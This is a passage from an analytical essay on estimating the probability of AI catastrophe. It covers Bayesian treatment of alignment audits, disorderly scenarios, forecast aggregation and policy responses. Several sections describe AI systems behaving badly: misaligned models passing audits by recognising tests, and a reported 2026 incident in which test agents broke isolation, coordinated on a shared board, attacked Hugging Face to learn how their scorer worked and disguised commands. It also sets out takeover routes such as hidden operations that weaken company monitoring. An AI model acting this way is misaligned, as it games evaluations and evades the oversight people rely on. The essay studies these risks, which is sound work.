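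A failed audit would raise both forecasters' estimates, because even one who distrusts passes has no reason to ignore failures. The estimate would rise from 20% to 80% for the forecaster who trusts the audit, and from 20% to 50% for the one who expects misaligned models to recognise it.

So far a pass has lowered both estimates, by different amounts. For the estimates to move in opposite directions, the forecasters have to disagree about something else, such as what it means when a model passes but writes that it may be in a test. The forecaster who trusts the audit thinks intelligent models notice tests whether or not they are aligned, so this estimate still falls to 5%, as it would without the remark. The other thinks misaligned models have more reason to look for tests. If this forecaster expects 80% of misaligned models to pass and voice suspicion, but only 40% of aligned ones, the likelihood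 ratio is 2 and the estimate rises from 20% to 33%.

Running more audits helps less than one might hope. For a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the tests, five passes in a row lower the probability of misalignment from 20% to about 5%. The forecaster who trusted the audit reached the same figure after one pass. Nearly all of the remaining 5% is the chance that the model is misaligned and recognises tests, which further audits of the same kind reduce only slowly. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the five results as independent. If a model that recognises one audit recognises them all, five passes may provide little more evidence than one.

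Forecasters can also misuse this argument by explaining every good result as a model recognising the test and every bad one as proof of misalignment. No audit could then lower their risk estimate. To avoid this, they can write down before an audit how often they expect aligned and misaligned models to pass. If a pass hardly changes their estimate however the audit is designed, they aren't using audits as evidence.

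### Findings that would count for a lot

Strong evidence here means a likelihood ratio of at least ten in either direction, which is enough to lower a 20% estimate to about 2% or raise it to about 71%. Friendly chatbots and a single case of blackmail in a fictional story are both much weaker evidence, because nearly everyone expects to see them whether alignment is easy or hard.

Researchers can partly measure the crucial number in the example, how often a misaligned model passes. One team can secretly train some models to have bad goals and others to be normal, and a second team can try to tell them apart. If the second team found nearly all the misaligned models, including highly capable ones that recognise tests, a pass would deserve much more trust. But deliberately planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, so even a good result would leave some doubt.

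Strong evidence that alignment is easy would be a version of Kutasov and colleagues' result that held up in much harder conditions. Several companies would train far more capable models in the same way, and outsiders would test them in situations the developers had never seen. The models would have to behave equally well when they thought their actions had real consequences. The evidence would be even stronger if the most capable models misbehaved least, because the main worry is that methods that work now will stop working later. Useful alignment research by AI would also count, if people could check it without relying on the system that produced it.

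The clearest evidence for hard alignment would be a model that passed thorough audits and then pursued a harmful goal in real use, with internal records showing that it had behaved well in the audits only because it detected signs of a test. One such case would prove that audits can fail in this way. Several cases at different companies, in models trained by the best available methods, would suggest that the methods are inadequate. The evidence could be just as strong if each new generation of models needed more safety training to reach the same score and still behaved worse in situations that training didn't cover. That pattern would mean the steam-engine approach was failing while there was still time to notice.

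Some plausible findings would be much harder to interpret. If models stop misbehaving in tests but also come to recognise every test, a forecaster who trusts audits will see success, while one who doesn't will see no new evidence. To check whether recognition explains the good behaviour, researchers could reduce a model's internal signs of recognition and see whether its behaviour changes. If it behaves just as well, recognition was probably not the reason, and the forecaster who had stopped at 17% should move most of the way to 5%.

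## If the arrival of powerful AI is disorderly: conflict, accidents and emergency responses

Even a badly misaligned AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might fail, because people, governments and other AI systems would try to stop it. Forecasters disagreed more about this last stage than about any other part of Carlsmith's argument, with estimates ranging from the superforecasters' 5% to Daniel Kokotajlo's 95%.

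In the invented scenario table, a disorderly arrival is four times as risky as an orderly one when alignment is equally hard. This ratio rests on the assumption that disorder mostly helps the dangerous system, which isn't obvious.

### Four disorderly courses

Several companies might develop powerful AI within months of one another, leaving many systems of similar ability running at once. If one of them tried to seize control, the others might expose it or fight it. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) trusts this kind of balance. He doubts that AI will cause extinction, and he argues that models anyone can download come with "built-in pacing", much as nuclear powers deter one another. But nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and rivalry also pushes companies to test less. The balance fails if the AI systems cooperate against people.

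Powerful AI could also lead to war between states. A government that feared a rival was about to gain decisive AI might attack first, and a government already at war would have little patience for safety tests. Even without a war, the fear of one limits caution. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A war could also stop AI development for years if it disrupted production at the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forecasters might not count the deaths from a nuclear war that began over AI, because LEAP's question concerns a catastrophe "directly caused by AI".

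An AI system could also gain part of what it needs and then make no further progress. It might run copies of itself on stolen computers that nobody manages to clear, but be unable to defeat an army. In September 2026 Amodei warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. That would be terrible, but people would still control most physical force and have a strong reason to shut AI down.

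In a serious accident, an AI error might black out a region and kill hundreds of people. A government could then order every large data centre to close within days, which might halt dangerous work that years of argument hadn't stopped. But officials who write rules in a hurry can also target them badly, or move the work into secret military projects that no outsider inspects.

Disorder can therefore raise or lower the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose that in an orderly world a dangerous system has a 40% chance of escaping control and, if it escapes, a 50% chance of taking over. If disorder doubles the chance of escape but halves the chance of takeover after escape, the overall risk stays at 20%. Disorder raises that risk only if it weakens oversight more than it hinders the system.

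How disorder changes an estimate may also depend on which catastrophe the forecaster has in mind. A long struggle between well-matched AI systems, or between armies that use them, makes it harder for any one system to take permanent control, but it could kill hundreds of millions of people. A forecaster who expects such a struggle might reasonably lower an estimate of disempowerment but should raise an estimate of global catastrophe as LEAP defines it.

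### Surviving without doing well

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued that humanity could get through a disorderly arrival of powerful AI, an outcome he called "success without dignity". Even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and produced no surprising insights, he gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

Karnofsky argued that the first AI systems with roughly human abilities might be safe, through luck or through fairly basic measures such as training some systems to find faults in others. Companies could then run enough safe systems to outnumber the unsafe ones. The safe systems could help to find a cheap alignment method that also works for more capable AI, demonstrate the danger well enough to persuade governments to impose strict monitoring, or repair security holes faster than attackers find them. Karnofsky thought any of these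 might be enough to prevent catastrophe.

He also argued that successful human projects usually look dreadful up close. Even a mosquito net with large holes can prevent malaria. Despite plenty of incompetence, people eradicated smallpox and have avoided using a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

But a capable AI system, unlike a mosquito, would search for holes in the net, and a single hole could be enough if people can't recover from what follows. Smallpox campaigners, by contrast, could fail in one district and do better in the next. Karnofsky's hope therefore depends on the early failures being small, and on safe systems defending well enough to offset the attacker's freedom to choose where to strike.

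He considered three objections of this general kind: that AI might pass quickly from human-level to far beyond it, that even human-level systems might develop ambitious goals of their own, and that attackers might win although defenders outnumber them. He thought each less than 50% likely. That is less comforting than it sounds, because any one of them could ruin the plan. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be

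1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

They are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, and people might survive even if one is right. But Karnofsky claimed only a "nontrivial" chance of success, so even a small chance is enough for his argument. It is a good answer to people who think ruin is almost certain, but it doesn't support an estimate of 2%. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 80% could accept all of it.

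### Does ignorance pull estimates towards the middle?

Nobody can predict how a struggle with powerful AI would go. That does not by itself mean everyone should put this last stage near 50%, but it is some reason to avoid extreme estimates such as 5% or 95%, because either would require a good deal of knowledge.

The 50% figure, however, comes from giving equal weight to two outcomes, takeover and no takeover. Another forecaster might list five: extinction, permanent disempowerment, a stalemate, a loss of control that people later reverse, and unbroken human control. Equal weights would give the first two a combined 40%. Splitting each of the other three into two outcomes would lower this to 25%. The same bias affects any list of futures, and a forecaster who doesn't know how likely the outcomes are has no basis for choosing one list over another.

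Estimates also depend on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default. Karnofsky regards takeover as a rather specific event, so he thinks anyone who is sure of it has to argue for it. Nate Soares regards survival as the specific event, because so much has to go right. Each treats uncertainty as a reason to expect his own default, so the same uncertainty supports a low estimate of takeover from Karnofsky and a high one from Soares.

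Even complete ignorance about this stage wouldn't bring the whole estimate near 50%, because it also depends on the earlier steps. If everyone's figure for Carlsmith's fifth premise were 50%, the product of the superforecasters' six medians would rise from 0.2% to 2.1%, and Kokotajlo's estimate would fall from 44% to 23%. The gap between them would shrink from about 200-fold to 11-fold.

The superforecasters could also object that they know something about how hard it is to kill or subdue very large numbers of people.

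### How hard it would be to kill a tenth of humanity

An AI catastrophe that met LEAP's definition would kill a larger share of humanity than the Second World War or the 1918 influenza pandemic. The definition's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is now about 830 million people. The war killed roughly 3% of the world's population in six years, and the pandemic killed between 1% and 5%.

Causing human extinction would be harder still. Some participants in the 2022 tournament pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and roughly ten thousand belong to isolated peoples who need nothing from the rest of civilisation. An AI system seeking resources or trying to prevent people from switching it off would gain little by hunting them down. One team compared them to raccoons, since neither would threaten such a system. The system would also need mines, chip factories and robots before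 it could do without human workers, and several armies would be trying to destroy this infrastructure while the system built it.

This is a strong argument against extinction but a weaker one against a global catastrophe, since a pandemic can kill a tenth of humanity without reaching every village. It also explains little of the disagreement. The ratio of each group's median for extinction by 2100 to its median for catastrophe roughly indicates how likely the group thinks an AI catastrophe is to kill nearly everyone. That ratio is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts, so the two groups mostly disagreed about whether a tenth of humanity would die.

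AI could disempower humanity without mass killing. An AI system could make itself indispensable to companies, governments and armies and then stop obeying them. People could survive in large numbers, including in remote villages, without any say in what followed. Concerned forecasters who expect this kind of catastrophe can therefore accept the argument that people in places like the Sahara would survive.

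Sceptics also expect people to contain the failures. The superforecasters' 5% was already an estimate for disempowerment, so their doubts can't rest only on how hard it would be to kill everyone. Containment depends on whether a warning comes in time and how people respond to it.

### Warnings, expected and real

Superforecasters and experts expect a warning event. In LEAP's ninth survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. The experts' overall probability is therefore about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

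The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, which means they expect about one in 31 futures with an AI disaster on this smaller scale to include a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters explained the difference by saying that warning events would trigger protective mandates first.

Weeks after the survey closed, there was a warning incident, though it was much smaller than LEAP's threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000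 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, an agent had disguised one command as another.

The three investigators, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read the enormous transcripts. These limitations do not easily explain the main findings. Some of the agents they studied risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which counts against expecting AI systems to keep one another in check. The agents studied all came from one company and had similar tasks, so the findings are weaker evidence about systems from rival companies.

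*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the break-in the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control, though the immediate damage was limited. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks. In those cases the models already had internet access, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a closed test.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. She expects that AI agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company by early 2027. Such agents could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of how it develops AI. By then, governments and armies might depend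 on the same systems.

"More than 50% of the way" describes a distance, so it shouldn't be used as a probability in a calculation. The remaining steps could be much harder than the earlier ones, since the agents in July were trying to pass a test, not hide from people. Cotra takes little comfort from that, because agents that did try to deceive people might not leave such obvious evidence. She isn't sure another clear warning will come.

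Her doubt matters a great deal to estimates that count on warnings. Suppose the risk in a disorderly arrival is 60% if nobody responds, and that an adequate response removes it. With an 80% chance of a clear warning and a 50% chance of an adequate response to one, the risk falls to

0.6 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 36%.

If later systems hide so well that the chance of a clear warning drops to 30%, the risk is 51%. If warnings remain likely but only a quarter of them lead to an adequate response, the risk is 48%.

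### How people responded in 2026

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its new models properly during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). After the attack, on 18 August, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra the following month, so the pause can't have delayed its products for long. By November it was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, and it conceded that isolated test environments alone could not contain them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

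The industry's public position also changed quickly. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed it. Berkowitz also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise people would know they only wanted rules that suited them.

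They have partly met that challenge. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might catch a hidden operation of the kind Cotra fears, but their access doesn't slow AI development. In December, Amodei was still arguing for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, in a second essay that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic had meanwhile circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the main bill before Congress, and it might even make it harder to block a dangerous model.

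Congress moved more slowly than the companies. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations cited the summer's incidents when they asked the Senate for binding safety standards. By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none.

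LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order didn't meet the forecast's terms because Anthropic had already released the models. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, though companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

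*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the administration was in effect requiring approval before release. The White House had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If officials use the approval process to hold back a new model on safety grounds, LEAP's condition will be met, possibly years before the experts' median date.

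Governments and companies therefore responded sooner than LEAP's experts had assumed, and to an incident that killed nobody. Some of the panel's forecasters had expected voluntary restraint to replace government action, but both increased in 2026. The response has had less legal force than the protective mandates some forecasters expected warnings to produce. So far it has consisted mostly of executive decisions, which a president can reverse, and promises, which companies can drop when a competitor catches up. None of these measures has yet been tested against a company that badly wanted to release a model.

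Forecasters should lower their estimates of catastrophe somewhat if they thought officials would ignore anything short of mass deaths, and raise them if they assumed the first clear warning would bring binding limits within months.

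## Stating ignorance and combining opposed estimates

How much a forecaster should revise an estimate after a warning like the Hugging Face attack depends on how much evidence the estimate rested on. A single number doesn't include that information, so nobody can tell how much weight it deserves relative to someone else's.

### Two people at 10%

Two forecasters might both give a 10% chance that the next generation of AI models will cause a serious accident, though one is mostly guessing and the other has studied a thousand comparable releases. Statisticians often describe this difference with a Beta distribution, which spreads a person's belief over every possible accident rate from 0% to 100%. Two numbers set its shape, and they work roughly like counts of past cases with and without an accident. The guesser might have Beta(1, 9) and the well-informed forecaster Beta(100, 900). The average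 rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 10% for both forecasters. But the guesser is 90% sure only that the true rate lies between 0.6% and 28%, while the other forecaster is 90% sure that it lies between 8.5% and 11.6%.

If the next generation causes an accident, both add one to their first count. The guesser's estimate rises to 2/11, or 18.2%, and the other's to 101/1,001, or 10.1%. The second estimate is far more resilient, but someone told only that both estimates were 10% could not have known this.

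The spread also affects long-range forecasts. At a constant and known rate, Evan Hubinger's 10% per decade becomes 54% by 2100. If the rate per decade were as uncertain as Beta(1, 9), the figure would be

1 − 9/(9 + 7.4) = 45%,

because each decade that people survived would be evidence that the rate was low.

Resilience makes no difference to a decision that someone has to make today and can't revise. Suppose a precaution costs $15 million and would prevent an accident that costs $100 million. Both forecasters put the chance of an accident at 10%, so the expected loss is $10 million and neither should pay for the precaution. Now suppose they can first run a test that is as informative as one more generation's record. The guesser sees a 10% chance of a bad result, which would raise the expected loss to $18.2 million. Buying the precaution would then gain $3.2 million, so the test is worth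 up to 10% of that, or about $320,000, to the guesser. It is worth nothing to the other forecaster, who wouldn't buy the precaution whatever the result.

Waiting can have the same kind of value, as long as any bad news comes before the catastrophe and the precaution is still available then. Someone who doubts, as Ajeya Cotra does, that another clear warning will come has little reason to wait, however uncertain their estimate is.

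### Ranges and the rules they need

Choosing Beta(1, 9) is already a strong claim, because it assigns a weight to every possible rate. A more cautious forecaster might give only a range, such as 1% to 20%, without weighting the figures inside it. Bets can reveal such a range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at odds of 1:99 and against it at 1:9, but would take neither side at any odds in between. That person's range is 1% to 10%.

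A range of probabilities doesn't determine a decision without a rule for using it. Suppose a $12 million precaution would prevent a $100 million loss that has a probability between 1% and 20%. The expected loss is between $1 million and $20 million. Someone who plans for the highest probability in the range will buy the precaution. Another common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. Buying wastes $11 million if the probability is 1%, and not buying costs an extra $8 million if it is 20%, so this rule favours not buying. A more permissive rule allows either choice, because each is best for some probability in the range.

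Giving a range is a more honest way to state ignorance, but the results of both stricter rules depend heavily on the ends of the range, which are usually the hardest part to justify. Raising the top from 20% to 40% would reverse the regret rule's result, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

A forecaster also cannot avoid the problem by treating all possibilities alike. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) commented on a model in which several layers of protection shield humanity from catastrophe, and argued that someone who is indifferent between the possibilities should reach a higher probability of doom than one might first think, because of how the layers are related. So even an estimate based on indifference depends on a model of what protects people.

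### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Another proposal is to separate the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, since only two are known to be blank, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

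Lohn writes such a position as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two alone:

probability = certainty for / (certainty for + certainty against).

This allows people with very different probabilities to have the same Belief. Lohn's example uses estimates of 0.1% from sceptics and 25% from concerned forecasters. The sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both have a Belief of 0.05%, so they agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it, which the sceptics consider strong and the concerned group considers almost non-existent.

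Ignorance in a triplet makes the probability more sensitive to new evidence, much as low counts do in a Beta distribution. If both groups found a little more evidence against catastrophe, worth 0.0015 in the triplet's second place, the concerned group's probability would fall from 25% to 14%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

But the 250-fold gap between the probabilities depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves out ignorance. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group from the same triplets. Lohn also presents the shared Belief only as a mathematical possibility, and the groups' stated reasons suggest that they disagree about the evidence for catastrophe too.

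Lohn also combines triplets, using two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are certainty that no catastrophe will happen or just ignorance. If they are certainty, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, agree on its absence with 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, and contradict each other in the other 29%. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the contradictions and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 3/71, or 4.2%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the contradictions as ignorance. A third method, logarithmic pooling, is for experts who have reviewed the same evidence.

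| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the experts are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

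Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Ordinary probability theory would give the same answer if both experts had started at 50% and then each found separate evidence that lowered their estimate. If they had both started at 5%, the same two estimates would mean that each had found separate evidence of danger, and the combined probability would be 46%. Under ordinary probability theory, the result therefore depends on where the experts started, which neither a probability nor a triplet records.

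Lohn concedes that the rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that choosing between them takes judgement. Experts would still be quantifying something they can't know, and they have had less practice with Belief than with probability. Lohn's practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of the formulas, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. They could then at least distinguish a forecaster who has good reasons to expect safety from one who hasn't seen much evidence of danger.

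### Combining 0.12% and 20%

Most people who combine forecasts use ordinary probabilities, and for opposed estimates the choice of method matters a great deal. The sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gave 0.12% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is 10.1%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, for which one multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

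√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of 1.7%.

The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the two groups has the correct picture and each is equally likely to be that group, because the law of total probability then gives the average of their estimates. This mean hardly depends on how low the sceptics' figure is. If they had said 0.0012%, a hundredth of their actual estimate, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.17%. The geometric mean's sensitivity is useful if the sceptics have good evidence for such a low figure, but it also means a single overconfident person could drag the result towards zero.

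The geometric mean suits people who have weighed similar evidence and whose errors are about as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. Another advantage is external Bayesianity, which means that if everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio of new evidence, they get the same answer whether they update before or after combining their estimates.

Tests on ordinary questions favour the geometric mean. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared several ways of combining about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. On nearly 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean had an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy more than switching methods did. But few ordinary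 questions produce estimates as far apart as 0.12% and 20%, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better here.

The geometric mean can also change when someone divides the outcomes differently. Suppose the sceptics split "no catastrophe" into a 90% chance that AI stalls and a 9.88% chance that it succeeds safely, while the concerned group gives those outcomes 5% and 75%. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a 3.1% chance of catastrophe instead of 1.7%, though neither group has changed its estimate of catastrophe. The arithmetic mean stays at 10.1%.

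The arithmetic mean seems the better starting point for these two groups, because they appear to hold different views of AI and of how resilient society is, rather than to share one view and make different errors in applying it. But the weights needn't be equal. Giving the concerned group 8% of the weight produces 1.7%, the same as the geometric mean. Anyone who prefers that answer but thinks only one view can be right should be able to say why the sceptics are more than ten times as likely to hold it.

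A combined number also hides how much forecasters disagree and how unsure each of them is. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's early surveys. For example, when asked how much of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter of experts expected more than half, and the bottom quarter less than 10%. If forecasts of catastrophe were similar, persuading everyone to agree would remove only about half of the variation. But the LEAP result comes from questions about AI's progress and adoption, and the balance could be quite different for catastrophe.

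### A distribution for every step

Forecasters can also state their ignorance about each step in a chain instead of only about the result. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Bates posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, does this with steps based on Carlsmith's premises. Bates asked 42 people from online forums for the probability of each step, assuming AGI is invented. Combining their typical answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasters. For each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to the first step, picked again at random for the second, and so on, then multiplied the answers.

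About half of the simulated forecasters ended up below 3%, and around 5% ended up at 50% or more. The results lean towards low numbers because one low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the best estimate.

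That 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds. Someone who took the simulation literally, as a list of equally likely worlds, should use the arithmetic mean, which is about 9.6%. A commenter showed that 1.6% is too low on that reading, because the risk is above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds, and those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7% to the mean.

More seriously, the simulation mixes different people's answers. Pessimists about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and random mixing removes that correlation. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, Ben Garfinkel's six probabilities multiply to 0.4% and Daniel Kokotajlo's to 44%, for an average of 22%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step would lower the average product to 7.7%. The effect was smaller in Bates's survey but still large. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers,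 the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the original 18.7%.

The essay's better point is that an average can hide two situations that call for different plans, though it doesn't establish that the risk is much lower than people thought. In the discussion that followed, Bates compared AI risk to buying a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder then reveals that houses wired by one incompetent electrician have a 50% risk and all others have 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying, rather than prepare for a 10% risk. For AI, the most informative question in the survey was whether people could contain a system that tried to take over. The superforecasters and Carlsmith also disagreed most on that question.

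### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

All of these methods start from somebody's judgement, and some critics think those judgements are too poor for governments to use at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as an academic exercise, but argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to give reasons those people can accept. They think nobody can justify these numbers to a sceptic, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones.

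A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. This is a strong argument against using track records to choose between 1% and one in a million. It matters less for the dispute between 0.12% and 20%. No comparable events exist, but if they did, twenty without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against 20%, since the chance of that would be only about 1% if the true risk were 20%.

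Forecasts of smaller harms might be a substitute. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees some promise in them because people can observe these harms, which may reveal something about larger ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal is much more doubtful, because AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and a trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear. Accidents with current systems can still test specific claims, such as whether developers notice when their agents cooperate against instructions, but they can't be extrapolated to extinction the way small asteroid impacts can.

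Harford also questions whether an accurate number would be useful. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have stopped the company from making the wrong product. Similarly, a government that knew the risk was exactly 10% wouldn't know whether to inspect data centres, fund alignment research or prepare for engineered pandemics. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that policymakers need to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. It's also unclear what the risk would be without safety work, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

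Like Gold, Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* to presenting p(doom) figures as measurements, and she adds that combining many hunches only produces another hunch. Her article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how easily the numbers get distorted.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. A government that rejects a measure certain to prevent a catastrophe, at a cost of 1% of the damage, acts as though the catastrophe's probability is below 1%. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, points out in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that everyone makes claims about the future, whether or not they call them forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor do so themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. An explicit estimate is easier to criticise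 than an assumption hidden in a policy.

But a decision doesn't imply a specific probability. Rejecting the measure shows only that the government put the probability below 1%, doubted that the measure would work, or cared more about something else. Hickman herself thinks the details of the estimates matter less than identifying the warning signs and asking policymakers how much risk they are willing to accept.

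Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Another reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

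Forecasters who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on some measures. If a measure would certainly prevent catastrophe, a forecaster at 0.12% and one at 20% should both support it when it costs less than 0.12% of the damage a catastrophe would cause, and both oppose it when it costs more than 20%. Their disagreement matters only for measures whose costs lie in between, which could well include a long halt to AI development.

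## What evidence would change the estimates

Forecasters who disagree about a long halt to AI development might still agree on what evidence would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate, and its value can be calculated before anyone knows the answer.

### How to measure what a question is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and sees a 20% chance that some question will be answered "yes" by 2030. A "yes" would raise the estimate to 13%. A "no" must then lower it to 3%, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

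0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

The estimate has a 20% chance of rising by eight points and an 80% chance of falling by two, so the expected movement is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points. Dramatic events often score low on this measure. A disaster that would raise the same forecaster's estimate to 50% but has a one in a thousand chance of happening produces an expected movement of only 0.09 points.

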